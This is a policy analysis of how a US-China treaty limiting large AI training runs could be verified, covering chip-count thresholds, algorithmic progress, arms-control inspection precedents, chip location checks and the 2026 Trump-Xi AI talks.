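The calculation of 32,000 chips can be turned into something a president could say on television:

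The other side would need about 32,000 powerful AI chips to break this limit in three months. With a tenth as many, breaking it would take two and a half years.

It is short and accurate, and sceptics can check it with a calculator. But it depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| The rival's chips are about as fast as an H100 | Nvidia's B200 is about 2.5 times as fast, so 13,000 would be enough |
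| The chips use a 16-bit number format | With the 8-bit format that many developers use, an H100 is twice as fast and the number of chips halves |
| The chips achieve 40 percent of their top speed | At 50 percent, 26,000 H100s would be enough |
| The rival trains a new model from the beginning | Improving an existing model can take far fewer operations |
| The forbidden model will always need 10^26 operations | Better algorithms reduce the number every year |

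Changing only the first two assumptions lowers the figure to about 6,400 chips, a fifth of the number in the president's sentence. A careful president would therefore give the chip count in H100-equivalents and say which number format the agreement assumes. The draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations on further training of existing models.

Opponents would also be right to point out that the sentence describes what the rival would need, not whether the United States would find it. Two and a half years is a long time to search, but satellites could miss a cluster of only 3,200 chips, so the president would be relying on sales records, informants and intelligence. The survey rates whistleblowers and interviews as likely to be effective, with strong precedent, although nobody can quantify the chance that someone will talk.

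### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate by Ho and colleagues from 2024, which put the reduction at a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that needs 10^26 operations when the agreement is signed would need far fewer soon afterwards:

| Years after signing | Operations for the same capability | H100s needed for 90 days |
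|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 11,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 |

After about a year, the cluster would be close to the size at which satellites stop being reliable. The run would also be well under the limit of 10^26, so it would no longer violate the agreement. After three years, a country that fully complied with the agreement could train a model that would have taken 27 times the permitted computing at the start.

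The president's figure of two and a half years would also be wrong. A rival with 3,200 chips would finish sooner if it waited two years to start, because the training would then take only about 100 days.

The factor of three is an average over past years, and progress can come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that a single invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of seven. Progress could speed up further if AI took over some of the research, according to the survey. The survey also cites an estimate that each year chips do about 1.6 times as much work per unit of electricity as the year before, which makes a cluster of a given capability harder to find by its power use.

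Scher and colleagues would respond by restricting research on better algorithms and by letting the treaty's technical body lower the limits. The body's director could lower them immediately if security required it, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved. This makes technical sense but is politically awkward. In 1988 the Senate insisted that no president could change the agreed meaning of the INF Treaty without its approval, and senators might be just as wary of letting an international official tighten a limit.

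### What is ready and what needs people on site

The survey, the draft treaty and the 2026 analysis by Koopmanschap and Barten give similar accounts of what is possible:

| | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Scher and colleagues | Koopmanschap and Barten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible now or within about a year | Registers, satellite images, chip counts, limits on connections | Registers and the grouping of chips in declared sites, within 120 days | Monitoring of chip production and detection of large sites |
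| Needs people on site | Chip counts, installing cameras, checking connections, reading code | Regular access to chips, approval of medium-sized runs | Regular access to chips, at least at first |
| Still in development | Secure location checks, repeating declared work, sealed processors | Remote control of chips, two to five years away | Cheaper automatic checks, with no dates given |
| Hardest problem | Telling permitted work from forbidden work | Ruling out a secret project with undeclared chips | Finding hidden sites as they get smaller |

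All three papers conclude that inspectors can make up for immature technology. The survey states most directly that a government can admit inspectors where a secure device does not exist yet. An agreement signed in 2026 would therefore depend on foreign inspectors in data centres, while one signed several years later might need fewer.

The two sources disagree about how hard it is to monitor known chips. The survey calls this difficult, because training and running a model both use the same simple arithmetic. Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to be manageable, partly because monitors who are unsure what a site is doing can have it shut down. But this assumes that the host government would let them, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

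The agreement among the three sources is weaker evidence than it seems because they are not independent. Aaron Scher worked on both the survey and the draft treaty, and Koopmanschap and Barten took their division of the problem from the treaty.

The estimates of when the technology will be ready are also rough. The survey's estimates are two years old, and it had low confidence in most of them. It assumed political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, which it called very optimistic. About a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure chips and thought they would still take the two to five years originally estimated. If the date keeps moving back like this, a leader who waits for technology that makes inspectors unnecessary could wait a long time, while better algorithms make violations harder to detect.

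## What the inspected side gives up, and why it might refuse

Inspectors in a rival's data centres would give a leader evidence to show critics at home, but they would also see things unrelated to the agreement. The rival government has its own critics, who will ask what the inspectors learned.

### When proof exposes a weakness

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that governments refuse inspections because an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. The usual explanation for the failure of arms control is that each side expects the other to cheat. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a government can always prove it is complying by letting its rival look.

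In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other watches it. A deal has to meet two conditions. The first is that cheating must not pay. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, this means

(λ + τ · (1 − λ)) · R ≥ λ · G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds before the watcher can react, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. R is the reward for compliance, which the cheater loses once the cheating is discovered. G is what the cheater would gain from the new weapons, and k is what the programme costs.

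Suppose R is 8, G is 40 and k is 1, which are invented numbers. The watcher then needs to detect at least 31 percent of attempts if the programme has a 10 percent chance of quick success, and at least 84 percent if the chance is 20 percent. Satellites that detect 40 percent of attempts would be enough for the slower programme, but the faster one would require inspectors.

The second condition is that inspection must leave the inspected state safe. The more the inspectors see, the better the inspecting state would do in a war or an arms race. Beyond some point, the inspecting state would gain more by using what it has learned than by keeping the deal, and it cannot credibly promise not to use it. If that point comes at 60 percent detection, no level of access makes the fast programme both detectable enough and safe to inspect. The two states then keep arming, although an agreement would have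 left both better off.

Coe and Vaynman show that without the second condition, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. But their model assumes that each state knows how much inspections would hurt the other, and governments have sometimes misjudged this badly.

### Iraq's palaces and Britain's empty cupboard

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, report that nearly all the obstructed visits were to sensitive places such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office. The office was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.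 American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it still had weapons.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this conflict between openness and safety, the United States and Iraq could have avoided the 2003 war. That is hard to know, since Washington had other reasons to want Saddam gone and Iraq planned to restart its weapons programmes once sanctions ended. Their evidence is more convincing for the narrower claim that a government can be keeping its promises and still have good reason to turn inspectors away.

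Inspections can also reveal that a country is weaker than its rivals and allies think. In the early 1930s, Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". If inspectors had exposed the shortage, France would have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The same powers had managed to limit battleships in 1922 without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily follow the work.

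The 1987 missile treaty also fits the theory, because the United States dropped its demand for "anywhere, anytime" inspections once it considered what Soviet inspectors might see. Coe and Vaynman argue that Moscow became more willing to accept inspections because Soviet political leaders decided their generals were resisting mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The leaders concluded that inspectors might embarrass the generals but would do little to weaken the country.

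Coe and Vaynman also claim that domestic politics hinders arms control only because each side refuses the access that would satisfy the other side's hawks. The Senate's record doesn't support this. Russian secrecy cannot explain why 15 senators accepted the Moscow Treaty, which had no inspections, and then rejected New START, which had them.

### Where AI data centres fit

Some technologies are much easier to inspect safely than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) rated 24 weapons technologies on two scales. One is how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how widely armed forces and civilian industry use the technology, which determines what else inspectors would see.

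Long-range missiles became easier to limit as they grew more distinct from space rockets. A proposed freeze failed in 1964, when the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for its space programme and its missiles. The United States wanted to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites, so Washington stopped asking for inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point to a 1971 American intelligence estimate that emphasised differences between the rockets themselves, and both changes probably helped.

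Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses, so inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about a country's other military forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they did not mention any wider military risk.

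Vaynman and Volpe put biotechnology in a "dead zone", where inspectors would need to look closely and would see too much. They also put drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles and modern space technology there. The only agreement they found in this group was the Biological Weapons Convention.

| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely is it used? | What governments agreed |
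|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since 1970 | Yes | Few uses | Limits checked by satellite, later with inspections |
| Nuclear technology | Hardly | Few uses | Regular inspections of civilian plants |
| Warships | Yes | Many uses | Limits without inspections |
| Biotechnology since 1953 | Hardly | Many uses | A ban without inspections |
| AI data centres | Large sites are visible, but their work is not | Many uses | Nothing yet |

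Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as microprocessors, so the last row extends the scales to a case they did not rate. They expect AI to fall into the dead zone, because military and civilian AI systems look alike and any difference would be deep in the code.

This forecast is too pessimistic for some kinds of AI agreement. A limit on the size of training runs would cover military and civilian runs alike, so inspectors would need to know only how much computing each run used, not which kind it was. But data centres would still be sensitive, because one site may serve paying customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. A large data centre is about as easy to spot as a battleship under construction, but spies can learn less about it by watching from outside.

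The evidence for the dead zone is also fairly thin, since it covers only five technologies, with two in the most favourable category. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments could instead agree on how they use AI, which others can observe without seeing the code, but then nobody can respond to a violation until it has done harm.

### How suspicion could feed on itself

Daley combines these problems into a feedback loop. His example is an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it. It would give both countries warning of new models without capping them.

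Monitors who check the size of a training run might also learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its shortages are, and how a leading laboratory works. The inspected government fears this, so it restricts what the monitors see. The restrictions leave doubt about compliance, which critics in the other country use to demand more access. That demand makes the inspected government more afraid of spying, and the cycle repeats.

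AI could make the loop worse, because software that is better at finding a forbidden run in the monitoring data is also better at finding secrets there. A government also has to consider what its rival could learn from the stored data a few years later, using more capable AI systems.

There is good evidence that fear of spying restricts inspectors' access, as it did in Washington in 1987 and Baghdad in the 1990s. But restricted access does not always leave much doubt about compliance. Battleships, for example, could be counted without inspectors. In an AI agreement, the most serious doubt would be about undeclared chips, and more access to declared data centres would do little to reduce it.

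Doubt does not always strengthen the critics either. Reagan kept almost all his Republican support when he accepted weaker inspections, and Bush won 95 votes for a treaty that had no inspections. Daley's loop is most plausible when the leader is a dove, because a dove's critics already have an audience.

The test ban talks that ended in 1963 are a useful check on Daley's argument, because fear of spying and worry about cheating were both strong. If the loop had operated freely, the two sides should have moved further apart on the number of inspections. Instead they moved closer but still failed to agree, so suspicion can prevent a deal even when the demands don't grow. Daley's argument works better as a warning about how talks could go wrong than as a description of how they usually go wrong.

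He also says that both countries must want warning from each other enough to give some in return, and this condition matters more than any of these links. A country that expects a lead in AI to bring it lasting dominance has little reason to tell its rival when the next big training run will start.

### Monitoring that answers one question

Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that the monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, so that the inspected government does not have to trust inspectors to ignore what they see. Experts would test what else the rival could work out from repeated answers or from combining them with other data. The system would limit how long anyone could keep the data, and the inspected government could check what the other side had collected.

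The scanning machine at the Votkinsk missile factory worked on a similar principle. As Coe and Vaynman describe it, the Americans wanted a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. The Soviet Union could accept this more easily than letting Americans open every canister.

An AI monitor would have a harder job, because it would have to answer the same question repeatedly. Suppose a data centre reports every day whether it is running a training job above the limit. Each report is just a yes or a no, but a year of them would show the rival when the laboratory trains its models and how long it takes. A report every three months would reveal much less, but a 90-day run could then be over before the rival heard about it, and the finished model could already have been copied.

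Daley acknowledges that his proposal has limits. Recent research has measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that this approach would work for a whole agreement against a hostile state. The filter also cannot control what intelligence agencies learn by other means.

A neutral inspectorate is a lower-tech version of the same idea. It would see everything and report only whether the country was complying. Coe and Vaynman note that in principle this removes the conflict between openness and safety, but both governments have to believe that the inspectorate is impartial and that the rival has not infiltrated it, the way the CIA infiltrated the United Nations inspectors in Iraq.

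### Whom a Chinese leader has to persuade

Unlike a US president, Xi Jinping does not need 67 Senate votes to ratify a treaty. Goldfien argues that hawks are better at making peace in democracies, because voters need convincing, while doves are better at it in autocracies, where the leader can act without convincing the public.

Besides Reagan and Gorbachev, Goldfien examines the peace between Israel and Egypt in the late 1970s. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, was a hardliner who could persuade Israelis to give back the Sinai Peninsula. Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, wanted peace and had little need to persuade Egyptians. Security men broke up student protests against his 1977 trip to Jerusalem, and he continued the talks after his foreign ministers resigned over them. Each leader also valued the other's reputation. Sadat thought a strong Israeli leader could deliver an agreement,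 and Begin's government came to believe that Sadat was sincere.

Both of Goldfien's cases succeeded, and both paired a democratic hawk with an autocratic dove. They show how such a pair can make peace, but they don't show how often other pairs succeed. Autocratic doves can also face dangers that don't show up in opinion polls. Islamist soldiers assassinated Sadat in 1981, partly because of the peace with Israel. Communist hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in 1991, for reasons that went well beyond arms control.

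A Chinese leader would therefore need cover mainly with generals, security officials and senior party figures. Goldfien expects such people to be well informed about foreign affairs, so a leader's reputation should not sway them much. They may know more than the leader. The Soviet generals knew what inspectors would find at their bases, and the political leaders had to work out whether the generals' objections were sound. A Chinese leader would face a similar problem if the army or the security services said that foreign inspectors in a data centre would endanger the country.

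American verification is designed to answer the charge that the rival will cheat. Chinese critics might also worry about cheating, but most of their objections that reach outsiders are about other things. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a May 2026 account by a participant in unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, describes several of these objections.

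Some Chinese experts fear that joint testing of AI models would be used to collect intelligence on Chinese companies and the government. They would probably consider "white-box" inspection, in which outsiders examine a model's code and internal numbers, a red line. But "black-box" promises, which give no such access, may be hard to verify. A leader who accepted inspections would need to show that the inspectors had stayed out of the code.

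Others doubt that American promises will last. They worry that Congress or a later president could abandon a deal, or could use China's disclosures as evidence that China was breaking the rules. Iran's experience makes this hard to dismiss, since the United States left the nuclear deal while inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. Monitoring Chinese or American chips cannot resolve this concern, but the deal's terms might, if they allowed China to resume restricted activities as soon as the United States left.

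Some Chinese observers also distrust Washington's motives, believing that it proposes limits when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. Former Biden official Chris McGuire has given them some grounds for suspicion. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, he wants safety agreements that would "likely place some constraints" on China's AI development, with "modest constraints" on American capabilities. A Chinese leader would find it very hard to present such an agreement as reciprocal.

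A deal between only the two largest powers would also hurt Beijing diplomatically. It would be hard to reconcile with Beijing's claim to speak for developing countries, which Beijing wants to include through the United Nations.

These are one writer's reports of what experts say, and China's leaders may weigh the matter differently. Xi did agree with Trump, during Trump's visit in May 2026, to set up a government dialogue on AI, according to the newsletter AI Safety China. But a dialogue is much easier to agree to than inspections.

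### What Americans make of a foreign dove

A Chinese leader's reputation could also affect how much cover an American president has. Mattes and Weeks tested the effect of a rival leader's reputation in 2021 with two survey experiments on more than 4,500 Americans in total. Respondents read about a future Russian president who closes military bases in the Arctic and says he hopes to find common ground. The researchers varied whether he was a hawk or a dove, how many bases he closed, and which country was stronger in the region. They asked whether the United States should close some of its own bases.

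When the United States was stronger and Russia closed one of seven bases, about 30 percent of respondents wanted to reciprocate if the Russian leader was a hawk, and support was 16 points higher if he was a dove. When Russia was stronger and closed one of nine bases, reciprocating would have left the respondents' country weaker. Only about 17 percent wanted to reciprocate if the leader was a hawk, and support was hardly any higher for a dove, even though respondents thought the dove more sincere by about 31 points in both cases.

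Closing most of the bases won more support for a matching American move, but it did not significantly reduce the hawk's disadvantage. This is discouraging for a hawkish Chinese leader who hopes to win over Americans with one large concession.

The experiments suggest that a dovish Chinese leader would be most useful to an American president while the United States is clearly ahead in AI. The United States still has far more computing power, but a president who waits for China to catch up may find the public less willing to support an agreement. However, the experiment concerned Russian bases rather than Chinese data centres, and nobody in it offered inspections. Inspections might matter more when the foreign leader is a hawk, because Americans doubt a hawk's word.

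### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Beijing has already objected to the idea of chips that report on their owners. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, an AI chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) reports that the regulator claimed the chip had a "backdoor", a hidden way in, because of tracking and remote shutdown technologies. The regulator told Nvidia to explain itself and submit supporting material, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

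Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates part of the notice. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips. It also said that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and shutdown technologies were mature. Both are reasons for suspicion, but neither proves that anyone had put a backdoor in the H20. Nvidia denied having any backdoors, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

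Beijing may have had commercial motives too. The summons came about two weeks after Washington let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China, and doubts about American chips help Chinese chipmakers. Then in January 2026 the United States began requiring certain chips to pass through American territory for testing on their way to China. This increased Chinese worries about tampering, according to an analysis published by Fudan University.

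The dispute complicates any plan to use features inside chips to verify an agreement. A chip that proves its location to an American server is also a tracking device. If the American government can switch the chip off, it has the remote control that Beijing complained about. The purpose might differ under an agreement China had signed, but the hardware would be much the same, and Chinese officials would have to explain why they now accepted it.

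Such features would not cover Huawei's chips anyway. Washington can order Nvidia to add a location check, but it cannot order a Chinese company that designs chips for Chinese data centres to do the same. Checking only Nvidia's chips would miss sites such as Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia and give Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei.

China could order Huawei to add its own checks. Beijing would trust that the Americans weren't using them to spy, but Washington would wonder whether the results had been falsified. Nvidia's checks have the opposite problem. This is why some researchers are trying to monitor the traffic in and out of a cluster with equipment that neither side has to trust.

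### Chinese inspectors in American laboratories

Under a reciprocal deal, Chinese inspectors would have the same rights in the United States. They might visit data centres that OpenAI or Anthropic uses. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also require the inspectors' approval for every medium-sized training run. American companies would worry about exposing their models and methods, and the Pentagon would worry about exposing any military work on the same machines.

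American politicians are already wary of measures far short of inspection. Semafor quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, as saying that even a channel for talking to China about AI would probably involve theft of intellectual property. It also cites a New York Times report that Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The refusal was sensible for a private company with no agreement to honour. But if an agreement let American inspectors examine Chinese models, Beijing could ask for the same access that Anthropic refused.

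In 1951 a CIA report advised limiting inspections to protect American secrets, even though it saw inspections as the only way to be sure of Soviet compliance. American officials later came to favour inspections, partly because the Soviet Union could already learn so much from America's open society. China can likewise read public American building permits and company announcements today, so its inspectors in the United States would learn less that was new than American inspectors would in China.

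That makes reciprocal access a better deal for Washington than for Beijing in one respect, though American companies have more advanced models to steal. An agreement that kept inspectors away from both sides' code would be easier for both countries to accept, but American critics could then say that nobody had checked what the Chinese chips were doing.

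## Would verification protect leaders who agree to AI limits?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. Their governments agreed to hold talks about its risks, warn each other of serious incidents and keep humans in charge of military decisions. They did not agree to limit AI development, and they did not mention verification in their published statements on AI. So no leader has had to defend a verified AI limit at home. The best evidence on whether verification would help comes from how Americans already argue about such a deal and from how AI differs from missiles.

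### Three summits and a hotline

Trump's visit to Beijing from May 13 to 15 was the first by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Washington had already punished three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces, and that Trump's science adviser had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI.

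The two governments still agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. Trump said he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, spoke of a protocol to keep advanced models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit said the whole relationship should rest on "fairness and reciprocity".

On September 20 Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks did not cover chip export controls. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) lists runaway AI agents among the risks the system was meant to address.

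A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *中美AI具體谈了什么？* (2026), connects the proposal to a story CNN published two days earlier. In the spring, American military analysts had used a chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and it wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapon parts to Iran. Aircraft were already on their way to intercept the ship when a senior analyst spotted the mistake. Neither government has linked the incident to the proposal, so the connection is based on the dates. But the incident is a good example of an accident that a quick call to Beijing might help contain.

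The summit in Washington later that week produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese statement kept the ordinary term. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and Beijing "in November 2026". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report. According to Huxiu, the two sides disagreed about who would set that threshold, and Beijing did not want Washington to do it alone.

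Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before releasing them. He added that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China.

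The third meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, lasted about an hour. Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He counted the agreement among the trip's major achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

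It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had announced no separate date for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions no session of the dialogue, and Bessent did not describe one in the interview that AsiaOne reported. On November 24, a Caixin column still described the exchange as scheduled for that month. Officials may have met without announcing it, but that would give neither president anything to show critics.

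### Promises that are hard to check

The promises that the two governments discussed in 2026 are mostly harder to verify than a limit on large data centres would be. The last two rows of this table show possible limits for comparison:

| Promise | What the other country could check |
|---|---|
| Keep humans involved in military decisions | Very little, because an attack looks much the same from outside whether a person or a program ordered it |
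| Report serious AI incidents | Only incidents that leak out or do visible damage |
| Test advanced models before release | The release itself, and the test records if the developer shares them |
| Keep dangerous models from terrorists | Whether a company has published a model for anyone to download, but not whether someone has stolen it |
| Build no cluster larger than 100,000 H100-equivalents | Satellite images and sales records would probably reveal one |
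| Train no model with more than 10^26 operations | Inspectors could check declared sites, but might miss hidden ones |

Trump could make these promises without much political cover because they required the United States to give up so little. Joe Biden had agreed with Xi in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise had no inspections either, and it didn't need a Senate vote. Neither agreement is much evidence of what would happen if a president accepted a limit on American companies.

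In Shenzhen, Trump gave Xi a different kind of assurance, saying they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). That assurance relies on personal trust, which verification is supposed to make unnecessary, and it would be of no use to Trump's successor.

Both governments talk about reciprocity. Xi used the word in Shenzhen, nine days after Bessent did. But if two countries make identical promises that neither can check, critics could still say that only one is keeping its promise.

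### What Washington's think tanks say

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, has already argued for a verified deal. Salvador (2026), in *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support, allies*, admits that China has not been a trusted competitor and has competed illegitimately in AI, but argues that technical verification would let the United States ensure compliance "without blind trust". Reagan took the same approach, which he described as "trust but verify".

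Salvador does not say which technical means he has in mind, and the deals he recommends would be hard to verify with the tools available. He wants agreements on stopping the spread of dangerous models and on acceptable uses of AI, but counting chips would not show who had obtained a model or what they were doing with it. His article also praises Trump warmly and suggests that the talks could win Trump a Nobel Peace Prize. The article shows that someone on Trump's side is willing to defend a deal with China, but the institute might judge the same deal differently if a Democrat had negotiated it.

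An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, takes the opposite view, that a deal would be impossible to verify. This is nearly true of some deals, such as a ban on research into better algorithms, which a few people could do in an ordinary office. It is much less convincing for a ban on enormous new data centres, which need years of construction and hundreds of megawatts of power. The best reply is to ask which agreement the critic means and how much cheating would matter. It also helps to ask what Washington would know about Chinese AI without a deal. Analysts already use satellites and sales records, and a treaty could add inspectors.

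R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, says that Washington should talk to Beijing but sign nothing. This is close to what the Trump administration has done. Talks can reduce misunderstandings, they need no Senate vote, and they set no limits for China to violate. But talks alone give the United States no right to enter a Chinese data centre, and violations become harder to find each year as algorithms improve. If the two governments only talk, they could at least test monitoring equipment together, as American and Soviet scientists did for nuclear tests in 1988.

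The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace proposes that the United States and China take parallel steps, each under its own laws. This would be faster than a treaty and would keep foreign inspectors out. Bush and Gorbachev made similar pledges in 1991, which removed thousands of nuclear weapons from service. As in 1991, the weakness is that American compliance would be easier to check from outside than the other side's, and American critics would ask about Chinese compliance.

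In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also scaled back his company's work. Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). A president who turned such a slowdown into national policy would face the same worry on a larger scale. Parallel steps by China would address that worry only if it published enough about its data centres for sceptical Americans to check that it had taken them.

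These four positions are largely compatible. Someone could think that a limit on algorithms is unverifiable, that talks should come first, that each country should start with its own rules, and that a limit on very large clusters would still be worth signing. The main disagreement is over whether any verifiable limit would be worth having.

### Chip tracking under a hawkish banner

The most advanced political effort to put monitoring features into AI chips is the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop smugglers from getting American chips into China, not to verify an agreement. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House. Cotton's version gave the Commerce Department 180 days after the bill became law to require a location check on advanced chips before export. It also required exporters to tell the department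 if they learned that a chip had gone somewhere it should not be.

Cotton is among the most hawkish senators, and he organised the 2015 letter from 47 Republican senators to Iran's leaders. His support for location checks could help a president who later wanted to rely on them. If the checks had been used to catch smugglers for several years, hawks would find it harder to argue that the technology was untested or that relying on it was naive. Companies would also have paid for much of the development, and engineers would know how often the checks failed.

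Hawks could still change their minds, as many Republican senators did about inspections between 2003 and 2010, and they would have a fair technical argument for doing so. An export check only has to show that a chip sold to Malaysia has not moved to China. Under an AI agreement, most of the chips being checked would be in China legally, and monitors would want to know whether each was still in its registered building. Checks based on the time a signal takes to return can usually identify a region but not a building. They would also need to withstand a government with far more money and expertise than a smuggler.

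The origin of these tools is a bigger problem in Beijing. China's internet regulator cited American plans for chip tracking when it summoned Nvidia over the H20. But a government can come to accept a tool it first saw as hostile. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union condemned American reconnaissance satellites as illegal espionage. In 1972 it promised not to interfere with them when they were monitoring compliance with SALT I. The satellites still took the same sort of pictures, but by then Moscow had satellites of its own and could watch the United States too.

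China would probably want similar reciprocity before it accepted location checks. American data centres might have to run checks whose results Chinese officials could read, on hardware that both governments had examined. Even then, the checks would differ from satellite monitoring because the chips sit inside the data centre, and Beijing fears that a tracking feature could come with a remote off switch. A satellite stays outside the country it monitors and cannot switch off a missile.

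Current American policy also reduces the number of chips that such checks would cover. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent abroad. Bessent said Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, but Chinese companies were ordering few of them while they tried to build their own. A location check on American chips will be less useful if China's largest clusters run on Huawei chips.

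Washington could encourage Beijing to accept monitoring by offering to sell it better chips on the condition that they are subject to location checks, but the offer would also give hawks a reason to oppose the deal. Even starting this negotiation would be difficult while both governments keep export controls out of their AI talks.

### How AI differs from missiles

Reagan could point to Americans living outside a Soviet missile factory, and television could show soldiers destroying the missiles. Satellite photographs of data centres are also easy to understand, but they don't show whether the owner is keeping a promise. The closest equivalent to the crushed Pershing missiles would be film of workers destroying AI chips. In three months, 32,000 H100s could exceed a limit of 10^26 operations. Those chips would cost about $1 billion at 2025 prices, and companies could put them to profitable,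 permitted uses, so neither government is likely to destroy many. Pictures of inspectors at a data centre's loading dock would be cheaper and more relevant to the agreement.

Missiles also gave governments something stable to count. An SS-20 was as much of a violation in 1991 as in 1988, whereas a fixed number of chips becomes more capable each year as algorithms improve. A treaty could account for this by lowering its limit on a schedule, perhaps starting at 10^26 operations and falling to a third each year, which would bring it to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. Senators could approve all the reductions in advance, without letting an international official change the limit. The limits would be too high if progress suddenly sped up, and the later ones would be harder to verify because a run that broke them would need only a few thousand H100s.

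It is harder to compare how quickly the United States could respond to a violation. Under the INF Treaty, it would have needed a long time to rebuild the missiles it had destroyed. An AI agreement that limited training runs would leave the data centres standing. If China broke the limit, an American company with a site the size of Colossus 2 could complete its own run of 10^26 operations in about three days, as long as the code and data were ready. A president could therefore make a strong public argument that the United States would be able to catch up within a week if China broke the agreement.

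That argument depends on learning about the violation before the rival has a finished model it could hide. Governments cannot confirm that every copy of a file is gone the way they can watch a missile being crushed. The rival might also have used the new model to speed up its research, in which case a matching training run would no longer close the gap.

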